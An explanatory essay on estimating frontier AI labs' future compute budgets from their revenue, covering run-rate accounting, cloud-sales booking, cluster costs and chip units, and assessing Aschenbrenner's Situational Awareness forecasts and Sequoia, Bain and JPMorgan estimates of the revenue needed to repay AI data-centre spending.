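# Projecting AI compute budgets from the revenue growth of frontier labs

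## How a revenue figure becomes a compute budget

Forecasters use the term "frontier labs" for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs build and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which supply the computing power, or "compute". A lab's compute budget is what it spends on compute in a year to train new models, do research and serve customers.

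Labs rarely announce their compute budgets ahead of time. Their revenue figures come out far more often, so forecasters commonly use revenue to estimate future compute. They take a lab's present revenue, assume a growth rate, and multiply the projected revenue by a ratio of compute spending to revenue. They then use an assumed chip price to convert the dollars into computing power.

Takeoff forecasts, which ask how fast AI could improve once AI systems do much of the research themselves, need an estimate of labs' future compute budgets. Training runs and experiments use chips, and so would AI systems working as researchers. A forecast of progress in 2029 therefore has to assume some amount of compute for that year, and what a lab can afford limits that amount. Better models also bring in revenue that buys more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives this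 loop as one reason to watch the labs' revenue closely.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

"Revenue" can mean either run rate or recognised revenue. A run rate is the revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Recognised revenue is what the company has booked for a completed quarter or year. The two are nearly the same for a business with steady sales, but they can differ for frontier labs, whose sales are not steady.

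A hypothetical lab earns $100 million in January, and its monthly revenue then grows by 10% each month. In December it earns $285 million, so it can announce a run rate of 12 times that, or $3.4 billion. Its actual revenue for the year, as reported in its accounts, is $2.1 billion. Both figures are correct, but the run rate is 60% higher because it assumes December's revenue for all twelve months. The next year's revenue will be $6.7 billion, about twice the December run rate, if growth continues at the same pace, and $3.4 billion if growth stops.

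The faster a company grows, the further its recognised revenue for the year falls below its closing run rate. When revenue grows smoothly by a factor *g* over a year, recognised revenue equals the closing run rate times (1 − 1/*g*)/ln *g*. That is 72% of the run rate for a company that doubles, 61% for one that triples and 39% for one that grows tenfold.

Real labs show gaps of this size. In *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, 董 cites Bloomberg to put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion, when its announced run rate had passed $9 billion. If the run rate had grown smoothly from $1 billion to $9 billion, revenue would have been only about $3.6 billion. Reported revenue was higher because much of the growth came early. The run rate rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in the first seven months, according to Epoch AI's collection of financial data, *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). 董 also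 reported that OpenAI expected about $35 billion of recognised revenue in 2026 and a year-end run rate of about $70 billion.

Companies also choose how to calculate a run rate, since no accounting standard fixes the method. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of spending by usage-based customers by 13, then adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, citing the company's stock-market filing). Willison (2026) quoted the same formula from a Reuters column in May, so the definition seems to have stayed the same since at least then. Anthropic's run rate by this method was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Its recognised revenue for the quarter that ended in September was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion over four such quarters. Anthropic cautions in the filing that its run rate can swing with holiday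 usage and is not a forecast.

A forecaster who has only run rates can use them to estimate revenue for a period. Epoch AI does this by fitting an exponential curve to the annualised figures reported in the press, reading off a value for each month and adding these up. It allows for an error of about 30% in each reported figure and two weeks in its date. For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, the totals came within 15% of other public estimates.

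### Sales through cloud platforms

Customers can buy a lab's models directly or through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. This is called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, which means it books only its own share as revenue. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). An accounting professor told Mills that the difference comes from how each company sees its role, particularly who controls the customer relationship and who has to deliver the product.

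The choice changes the totals considerably. OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026 was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion in a version prepared for investors who wanted a figure comparable with Anthropic's. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's confidential prospectus, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) had estimated a much lower share for the cloud platforms, 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models for customers. Epoch AI knew roughly how much Anthropic had paid the platforms, but assumed that they kept 20 to 40 cents of each dollar.

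The $70 billion version of OpenAI's figure is best treated as a rough estimate. According to 董, investors who tried to convert one company's number to the other's basis concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. The contracts also change, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has had no share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's platform since a renegotiation in April 2026. It is unclear how that fits with a $20 billion adjustment for partner sales half a year later.

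The two methods can also count compute differently, which is a more serious problem for a compute budget than the difference in sales. Anthropic pays for the compute behind its cloud sales. Under OpenAI's older arrangement, Microsoft paid for the compute and OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue. Suppose two labs each sell $10 billion directly, using $8 billion of compute, and another $5 billion through a cloud platform, using $2 billion of compute. The lab on Anthropic's terms reports revenue of $15 billion and compute of $10 billion, or 67 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. The lab on OpenAI's older terms reports $11 billion and $8 billion, or 73 cents. A forecaster would credit the first lab with a third more revenue and a quarter more compute, even though the two labs have identical customers and chips.

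### Cluster price, yearly cost and compute budget

Headlines about "a $10 billion cluster" and "$10 billion of compute spending" describe different things. A cluster is a large group of AI chips that can work together on one job. Building one is a one-time cost, counted as capital expenditure, or capex. The yearly cost of using it is the rent or, if the lab owns the chips, their loss of value plus power and upkeep. A lab's compute budget is the sum of these yearly costs over everything it uses.

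A hypothetical $10 billion cluster shows how a cluster's price differs from what a lab pays each year to use it. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), so about $8 billion goes on equipment and $2 billion on the building and everything else. If the equipment lasts five years and the building twenty, the cluster loses $1.7 billion of value a year. If electricity, staff, interest and the owner's profit add $1.3 billion, a lab that rents the whole cluster pays $3 billion a year rather than $10 billion upfront. If it also rents other capacity for $9 billion a year, its annual compute budget is $12 billion.

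Cloud companies have owned most frontier labs' compute. Tully found that Anthropic had capex of only $482 million in the first half of 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts its compute and infrastructure costs for the same period at 55% of its $16.3 billion of revenue, or about $9 billion. Using capex as the compute budget would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of almost 19. The gap will probably narrow, because Anthropic has begun to buy the chips itself for some data centres that other companies operate.

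### Chips and gigawatts as units

Forecasters often describe the computing power a lab gets for its money in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 comes to 2.53 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2 to about 0.66.

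Companies more often state their computing capacity in gigawatts, the electrical power that the equipment can draw. How much computing power a gigawatt supports depends on the chip. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, a gigawatt of H100s provides about 690,000 H100 equivalents, and a gigawatt of GB200s about 1.2 million. It also depends on whether a company counts only the computing equipment or the whole facility, since a facility with its cooling can draw up to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment alone.

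OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power for the end of 2025. Based on the Nvidia chips that power was likely running, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also made a separate estimate from spending, dividing a yearly rate of spending by the hourly price of an H100e and by the 8,760 hours in a year. OpenAI's cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, scaled up to a year-end rate, gave 1.64 million H100e. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that spending can be used to estimate the number of chips.

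Spending is a less reliable guide to computing capacity when labs buy different chips. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's total, yet OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google and that much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capacity may also be biased.

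### The two relations

Two short formulas carry most revenue-based projections:

compute budget = revenue × revenue multiple

growth in computing power = growth in spending × improvement in price-performance

The revenue multiple is the cost of the compute divided by the annual revenue thought to justify it. Price-performance is the computing power a dollar buys. Forecasters write growth as a factor, so 3x means tripling, and they multiply these factors to combine them.

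The multiple is easy to misuse because authors use different costs as the numerator. If the hypothetical lab above has revenue of $10 billion, its multiple is 1.0 for the price of the big cluster, 0.3 for that cluster's yearly cost and 1.2 for the whole compute budget. The choice of revenue figure matters just as much. Anthropic's $6.8 billion of cloud compute in 2025 was about 1.5 times its recognised revenue but only about three-quarters of its year-end run rate. Applying the 1.5 multiple to the run rate would therefore give a budget about twice the actual one.

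A multiple above 1 means that a lab spends more on compute alone than it earns. Investors cover the gap because they expect later revenue to be far larger. According to figures Epoch AI gathered in September 2025, OpenAI's cloud bill for that year was on course to exceed $15 billion, while its revenue run rate was $13 billion. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. It later raised enough to hold $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, including $65 billion from a single funding round in May 2026. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of the money returns to them. Ehsan observes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

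In this example, the lab keeps its multiple of 1.2 while its revenue triples each year. Price-performance improves by 1.4x a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. An H100e initially costs $2 an hour, close to the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic effectively paid in 2024.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
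| Compute budget (× 1.2) | $12 billion | $36 billion | $108 billion |
| Price of an H100e for an hour | $2.00 | $1.43 | $1.02 |
| Computing power | 0.68 million H100e | 2.9 million H100e | 12.1 million H100e |

Computing power grows 3 × 1.4 = 4.2x a year, or nearly 18x over the two years. The amount investors must supply for compute also grows, from $2 billion to $18 billion, even though the multiple stays the same.

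The most doubtful assumption is that the multiple stays constant. If it fell from 1.2 to 0.6 during the first year, the budget would rise only from $12 billion to $18 billion, and computing power would grow 2.1x instead of 4.2x. Anthropic's multiple fell more steeply, from about 2 in the first half of 2025 to 0.55 in the first half of 2026. Its revenue grew 14x over the same period, so its spending on compute grew a little less than 4x. Zinner explains that Anthropic had committed to much of its capacity in advance, and revenue grew faster than the cost of those commitments. A forecaster who predicted the revenue correctly but kept the multiple at 2 would have forecast more than three times the actual compute spending for early 2026.

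The fall was interrupted in the third quarter of 2026, when compute's share of Anthropic's revenue rose to 58%, or $9.9 billion, from 48% in the second quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Anthropic bought about half of that compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A lab that needs chips quickly can therefore get less computing power per dollar even in a year when chips improve.

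## Situational Awareness: the 2024 case for clusters costing $100 billion and more

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion clusters to $100 billion and then trillion-dollar ones. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he argued that companies could build such clusters and would want to pay for them.

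Aschenbrenner starts with the growth of training compute rather than revenue. He works out what the clusters would cost if that growth continued, then asks whether AI revenue could justify the spending.

### From a compute trend to a cluster price

Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. He takes public estimates of about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and counts them as 10,000 H100e. He prices the cluster in two ways, and both give roughly $500 million. The first is to rent the A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years. The second is to buy 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, for $250 million, and double that because he assumes chips are half the price of a cluster. He rejects the often-quoted figure of $100 million, which covers only the rent during the training run, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters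 for three months and because a lab also needs compute for experiments and failed runs.

He then assumes that training compute keeps growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the largest cluster | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
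| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The costs between the first and last rows are only order-of-magnitude estimates. At a constant growth rate, costs would rise 2.6x a year from $500 million to $1 trillion, reaching $3.3 billion in 2024, $22 billion in 2026 and $150 billion in 2028. Since computing power grows 3.2x a year, price-performance would have to improve by about 22% a year to match those costs.

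Aschenbrenner suggested that an improvement of about 35% a year would give the trillion-dollar price. Over all eight years, that rate would bring the 2030 cluster down to about $450 billion. He expected some costs to rise because companies would have to build new power plants instead of renting old ones, and he called the figures very rough. The final price could therefore be off by a factor of two even if the compute trend held exactly.

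He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The trillion-dollar cluster in the last row was for what came after AGI, or in case AGI proved harder than he expected.

### Total yearly investment

The largest cluster is one purchase by one company. Aschenbrenner separately projected the world's total annual spending on AI computing, which includes chips used to serve customers and the clusters of rival labs.

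| Year | Yearly AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's current leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 4 times current output |

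Aschenbrenner estimated AI investment in 2024 at $100 billion to $200 billion. He started from Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were approaching $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. He then allowed for AI chips sold by other companies and for non-chip costs, which were close to half of data-centre spending.

The growth rate is less well supported. Aschenbrenner's "best guess" is that the world's yearly AI investment doubles every year, which he contrasts with 3x a year for the largest clusters. But the 3x is growth in computing power, while the doubling is growth in dollars. The price of his largest cluster grows about 2.6x a year, so the gap is smaller than it looks. That price still rises from 2% of the world's yearly AI investment in 2024 to over 12% in 2030. He expected this because a few leading labs would take a larger share of the chips.

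Situational Awareness also cites a forecast by the chip company AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. It estimates that this implies more than $700 billion of total spending once buildings, power and networking are included. Its own projection is higher, with investment passing $1 trillion in 2027.

### The revenue extrapolation

The revenue argument rests on two press reports about OpenAI. The company's revenue run rate doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. At that pace, revenue would grow 4x a year. Aschenbrenner expected the run rate to reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. He also estimated that a big technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta would reach $100 billion in revenue from AI in mid-2026, which he called a very naive extrapolation.

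The dates in Situational Awareness are somewhat early even on its own assumptions. Growing from $2 billion to $10 billion takes 2.3 doublings, or 14 months, which gives April 2025. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes another 20 months, which gives December 2026. A $100 billion run rate in mid-2026 would require reaching $10 billion in late 2024.

Two data points are also weak evidence of a growth rate. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, fitted a curve to several reports of OpenAI's revenue and found growth of 9.4% a month, a doubling time of nearly eight months. At that pace, revenue would grow from the same $2 billion in February 2024 to $100 billion around September 2027. That is nine months later than the estimate from two data points, though the doubling time is less than two months longer.

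The extrapolation also takes a growth rate from one kind of company and applies it to another. The rate comes from OpenAI, a startup with almost no revenue two years earlier, while the $100 billion is for a company that already sells $100 billion to $300 billion of other products a year. Aschenbrenner mentions an estimate that Microsoft already had about $5 billion of extra revenue from AI, but gives no growth rate for it. A large company can sell AI to its existing customers, which might make growth easier. Microsoft and OpenAI might also both count some of the same revenue, since Microsoft sold OpenAI's models.

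The existing customers are the basis of his second argument. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, the revenue would be

350 million × 1/3 × $100 × 12 = $140 billion a year.

Reaching $100 billion would take only 24% of subscribers at the same price. Aschenbrenner argues that the add-on would be worth $100 if it saved an average worker just a few hours a month. But the result is sensitive to the guesses about both the share of subscribers and the price. If a sixth of subscribers paid $50, the add-on would bring in $35 billion. The calculation also assumes that Microsoft could charge close to what the add-on is worth to the buyer, which competitors with similar models would make difficult.

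Aschenbrenner named slow adoption as a big uncertainty. He wrote that companies would have to reorganise their work to benefit from chatbots, which could hold revenue back until models could work more like a new colleague. Revenue might then jump, unlike a steady doubling every six months. He did not try to quantify this path.

### The implied revenue multiple

Aschenbrenner gives no revenue multiples, but his figures imply them. The prices for 2024, 2026 and 2028 come from the smooth line above.

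| Cluster | Price | Annual revenue set against it | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.5 billion | $2 billion (OpenAI, February 2024) | 0.25 |
| 2024 | $3.3 billion | $10 billion (expected by early 2025) | 0.33 |
| 2026 | $22 billion | $100 billion (one large company, mid-2026) | 0.22 |
| 2028 | $150 billion | no figure; $600 billion at a multiple of 0.25 | – |
| 2030 | $1 trillion | no figure; $4 trillion at a multiple of 0.25 | – |

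He argues for the first two multiples directly. He writes that the revenue of OpenAI and Microsoft would have paid off the GPT-4 cluster, and that a 2024 cluster would "easily pay off" if revenue stayed on course for $10 billion. For 2026, he argues for the revenue figure but does not compare it with the price of a particular cluster.

Aschenbrenner mostly assumes that revenue will grow beyond $100 billion, though he admits that "it gets harder to see the contours" at that point. He notes that white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so the revenue from automating even a fraction of their work could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. If those wages totaled $30 trillion, the $4 trillion in the last row would be 13% of them. This argument concerns how large the market could be if AGI arrived, and gives a forecaster no reason to expect the revenue if it does not.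 Aschenbrenner also uses the same cluster to argue that AGI might arrive.

Extending Aschenbrenner's growth rate does not give a plausible revenue forecast for 2030 either. If annual revenue kept doubling every six months, it would rise from $100 billion in mid-2026 to $25.6 trillion in mid-2030, about 85% of the world's white-collar wages if those are $30 trillion. Growth has to slow at some point, and when it slows determines whether revenue can pay for the later clusters.

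The multiples are also low because they cover one cluster and not the whole compute budget, which for Anthropic came to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Revenue of four times a cluster's price therefore does not mean that the cluster has paid for itself. The $500 billion of total investment in 2026 is five times the $100 billion that he expected one company to earn, so the rest of the industry would have to earn a great deal too. Investors separately considered how much revenue would repay the whole investment.

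Aschenbrenner thought that companies would invest ahead of revenue. Clusters and models take years to build, so a company has to order chips before it knows how much they will earn. In his account, a company that gets good returns on one order is then willing to make the next one ten times larger. He also wrote that companies were struggling to find sites and power for training clusters in 2024, and that this seemed to limit them more than willingness to spend. Sites and power took longer to obtain than chips, which took a year.

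### Railways, Apollo and wartime borrowing

To show that $1 trillion a year is possible, Aschenbrenner compares it with earlier efforts. It would be about 3% of US GDP. The other figures are:

- The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each reached 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year today.
- American telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001.
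- British railway companies invested a total of about 40% of one year's British GDP from 1841 to 1850. The same share of US GDP would be $11 trillion over a decade.
- China has invested over 40% of its GDP every year for two decades, which would be $11 trillion a year in the US.
- In the First World War, Britain, France and Germany borrowed over 100% of GDP, and the US over 20%. In the Second World War, Britain and Japan borrowed over 100% and the US over 60%.

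Most of these comparisons don't show whether the investment would be repaid, because governments funded Apollo, the atomic bomb and the wars without expecting customers to repay them. They do show that a country can find the labour and materials when it has to. China's figure covers all the country's roads, factories and apartment blocks, so it is a poor guide to how much one industry can absorb.

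Railways and telecoms are closer comparisons, because private investors financed them for profit. Both booms ended in heavy losses for many of those investors, although people kept using the tracks and cables. These cases support the claim that private markets will finance a very large network before it earns revenue, but if anything they weaken the claim that the revenue will then be enough.

Aschenbrenner's examples of private investment match the scale of his projections only for the nearer years. British railway spending averaged about 4% of GDP a year, a slightly larger share than his $1 trillion for 2027 would be of US GDP. His $8 trillion for 2030 would be roughly a quarter of US GDP. Some of that would be spent in other countries, but none of his private examples comes near it.

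### Checks in 2025 and early 2026

In January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's AI business had reached a run rate of $13 billion, up 175% from a year before. OpenAI reached $10 billion in June. Microsoft had therefore met the $10 billion milestone on time, and OpenAI was a few months late. Both were growing more slowly than 4x a year, Microsoft at 2.75x and OpenAI at about 3.3x since February 2024. At 2.75x a year, Microsoft would reach $100 billion in early 2027.

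Investment was on schedule or slightly ahead. A steady path between Aschenbrenner's figures for 2024 and 2026 gives roughly $300 billion for 2025, and Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a combined total of about $320 billion. Some of that was for warehouses and ordinary computing, but other companies and governments were also buying AI chips.

Single clusters were behind the trend, which projected about 300,000 H100e and 0.3 gigawatts by mid-2025. Meta had trained on a cluster of just over 100,000 H100s, and Elon Musk's xAI had built Colossus, with 100,000, and was expanding it to 200,000. A cluster of 100,000 would have matched the trend a year earlier. Companies seem to have bought enough chips, since Meta alone had planned for 350,000, but getting power to one site and connecting the chips took longer.

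For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude grade the essay in March 2026 and Google's Gemini challenge the results. Infrastructure investment was ahead of the forecast, but revenue was behind, with a best figure of $60 billion against the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner expected by mid-2026. A reader objected that this was a small miss with three months still to go. If revenue doubled every six months, $60 billion would have become about $85 billion by the end of June, so the objection is fair about the size of the error, though the forecast would still have missed its date. The $60 billion was also a generous estimate, since OpenAI and Anthropic had run rates of about $25 billion and $20 billion that spring.

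In May, Dubach (2026) similarly concluded in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the infrastructure forecasts had mostly held up, but that Google had not reached $100 billion of AI revenue. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with identifying power as the constraint before most of the industry did. Aschenbrenner was less accurate on the details. He had written that efficient gas power plants could be built in about two years, but by 2026 buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of up to six years.

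Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the forecast. He runs a hedge fund with more than $1.5 billion under management, according to Fortune (2026), and the essay became its investment thesis. Dubach points out that much of what he recommends to governments would raise the value of his investments. This is a reason to look closely at the places where he assumes the revenue, though it does not make the numbers wrong, and anyone can check them.

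### The 2026 forecasts against late 2026

Each of the three forecasts for 2026 looks different depending on what one counts.

| Forecast for 2026 | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue: $100 billion run rate by mid-year | Anthropic: $81 billion at the end of October | Anthropic and OpenAI: $131 billion in autumn |
| Largest cluster: 1 million H100e, 1 GW | Colossus: 220,000 chips, at most about 560,000 H100e | All of OpenAI's capacity: 1.74 million H100e, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 |
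| Investment: $500 billion | Four largest US companies: $725 billion | Worldwide: about $1 trillion |

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion in annual revenue clearly refers to one company in this chapter, but he is less precise elsewhere. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) quotes a later chapter in which AI brings "$100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies" by 2025 or 2026, which could mean each company or all of them together. The forecast was wrong for a single company, because no lab had reached $100 billion by mid-2026. Anthropic was still below that level in October, as Ehsan reported from the company's filing. Anthropic and OpenAI together had passed $100 billion by autumn, even using the lower figure of $50 billion for OpenAI.

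The growth rate behind Aschenbrenner's forecast proved more accurate than its date. If OpenAI's $2 billion of February 2024 had doubled every six months, it would have reached $80 billion to $85 billion by the end of October 2026. Anthropic's run rate was then $81 billion, so a simple extrapolation made in 2024 would have been almost exactly right if applied to whichever lab was ahead. OpenAI's doubling time over the period was about seven months, or a little over six using the $70 billion figure meant for comparison with Anthropic. This is good evidence that growth had not slowed much by then. The choice of company still matters, because Aschenbrenner expected the revenue at a technology giant that could use it to build clusters, and Anthropic rents most of its compute.

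His forecast was also unusual when he made it. Citi's *AI* (2025) put the industry's AI revenue at $43 billion for 2025 and forecast $780 billion for 2030, or growth of about 1.8x a year. At that pace, industry revenue would have been $77 billion in 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter and told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis. Adjusted profit leaves out some costs, but a lab that is near profit while paying for its compute is better evidence of whether the investment can be repaid than the railway comparison.

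Whether the cluster forecast came true depends on whether one counts a single site or a company's whole fleet. Across all the compute it uses, OpenAI passed a million H100 equivalents (H100e) and a gigawatt a year early. Evidence for a single cluster of that size is weaker. The Business Engineer, a business newsletter, reports that Colossus, now owned by Musk's company SpaceX, has 220,000 chips. Even if all of them were GB200s, they would equal a little over half a million H100e. Colossus may not be the largest cluster, so this does not prove that the forecast failed.

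Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that labs would find power far more easily if they could spread one training run over many locations. The price of the largest cluster would then be a weaker guide to a lab's budget. The 2028 row cannot be checked yet. Meta has planned 7.5 gigawatts for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, close to the 10 gigawatts on the trend, but a plan does not guarantee when the site will operate or that its chips will work on one job.

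Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion in AI investment for 2026 was too low. The Business Engineer estimates worldwide capex of about $1.04 trillion that year. This is one commentator's rough estimate, and it includes spending on things other than AI. But AI investment reaches $500 billion if at least about half of the total is for AI, or about 70% of what the four largest companies spend. If nearly all of the total is for AI, investment reached $1 trillion one year earlier than Aschenbrenner expected.

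The order of events is a problem for the explanation of company spending in Situational Awareness. Situational Awareness predicted that large technology companies would become willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars each when AI revenue reached a $100 billion run rate. The four largest spent about $180 billion each in 2026, on average, although Google was still short of that run rate in May and Anthropic in October. Their existing businesses provided the cash, and they invested based on the revenue they expected. A forecaster who waited for the milestone before raising the investment forecast would have raised it too late.

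## The $600 billion question: how much revenue would pay for the data centres

Investors often run this calculation in reverse, starting with what companies are spending on data centres and working out how much revenue would repay it. If actual revenue is far below that, other businesses or new investors have to cover the difference, and compute budgets can grow only as long as they are willing to do so.

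### Cahn's two doublings

David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published the best-known version. It needs only one input, Nvidia's sales. In September 2023, Cahn's *AI’s $200B Question* started from chip sales of $50 billion a year. He doubled this to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could keep half of their revenue. By June 2024, Nvidia's forecast run rate had tripled to about $150 billion, and Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* updated the result:

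$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

Cahn compared these totals with a generous guess at AI revenue. In 2023 he assumed $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, $5 billion each for six other companies, and $1 billion for OpenAI. That left a "hole" of at least $125 billion, which grew to $500 billion in the 2024 version.

The reason for the first doubling has changed. In 2023 Cahn wrote that each dollar spent on a chip requires about a dollar of energy. The 2024 version adds buildings and backup generators, and by 2026 the second dollar covered capital expenditure other than chips. Cahn defends the ratio by noting that Nvidia used the same one in a 2023 presentation to analysts.

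Cost figures from Goldman Sachs allow a separate check. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, assume $80,500 for a new Nvidia chip and its share of the server. The chip draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overheads. Each kilowatt costs $15,000 for the building and $2,500 for new power supply. If both costs apply to the full 3.6 kilowatts, the total is

$80,500 + 3.6 × ($15,000 + $2,500) = $143,500,

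or 1.8 times the cost of the hardware. Doubling is slightly too much for an Nvidia data centre. But Lee and Greenbaum also assume that Nvidia receives only 75% of what companies spend on AI computing hardware. If other chips have similar overheads, total investment is about 2.4 times Nvidia's sales. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, expects his rule to undercount for this reason, and because memory has become much more expensive.

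In the second doubling, Cahn assumes that half of what customers pay is available for compute. That was about right for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent 48% of its revenue on compute. But the cloud companies that rent it the compute also need a profit. Cahn left their margin out in 2023, and in 2026 he made the same 50% cover both the cloud company and the company selling the AI product. If a cloud company keeps 30% of what Anthropic pays it, only 34 cents of each dollar from customers is left for the data centre, and Cahn would have to triple the figure at this step instead of doubling it.

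The $600 billion is the revenue that one year's data centres must bring in over their whole life, not annual revenue. It can fairly be compared with a year's revenue if spending stays level. If chips last five years, for example, five years' purchases are in use at once, and each brings in a fifth of its lifetime revenue that year. When spending grows fast, there are few older chips relative to new ones, so the revenue needed in the current year is much lower than $600 billion.

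Spreading Cahn's totals over five years greatly reduces the revenue gap in the 2026 update. The totals were $200 billion in 2023, $600 billion in 2024, $840 billion in 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. They add up to a little over $3 trillion, or about $630 billion a year over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $120 billion that month, according to Axios. Required revenue was therefore about five times their combined run rate, compared with more than twelve times using the headline figure of $1.5 trillion.

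Cahn checks the $1.5 trillion figure by doubling the $750 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend on data centres in 2026. The match supports the first doubling, but it doesn't test the second, because both methods use it.

### Larger estimates from Bain and JPMorgan

In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain estimated that the AI industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. According to its report *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?*, meeting demand would take $500 billion of capital spending a year, and cloud companies can sustainably spend about a quarter of their revenue this way. Bain does not state a rate of return or repayment period. The one-quarter ratio comes from businesses that have run ordinary cloud computing for years, so it may be a poor guide to a young industry whose equipment is mostly AI chips.

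To see where the money could come from, Bain then assumed that companies would move all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud. It also assumed that they would use AI to save about 20% of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and research, and would spend all of the savings on data centres. This covered $1.2 trillion and left a shortfall of $800 billion. The assumption about savings is extremely generous, since companies would presumably keep some of the money or cut their prices. But Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) counts budgets and savings only at American companies while describing the shortfall as global, so including savings in other countries would make it smaller.

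Spending passed Bain's 2030 figure almost at once, as the four largest American technology companies alone planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Bain's next report put annual spending at up to $1.5 trillion by 2031 and the revenue needed to support it at $6 trillion, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). The revenue needed is still four times spending, so it rose only because the spending forecast did. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* reports that existing uses of AI could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, and that Bain expects the rest will have to come from new products, autonomous systems and robotics.

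JPMorgan's estimate is much lower, at about $650 billion of revenue a year. In November 2025, its analysts calculated that a 10% return on more than $5 trillion of AI investment through 2030 would require this much. Their note, quoted by Tom's Hardware, says the revenue must continue "into perpetuity". J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the figure in January 2026 and equated it to $35 a month from every iPhone user.

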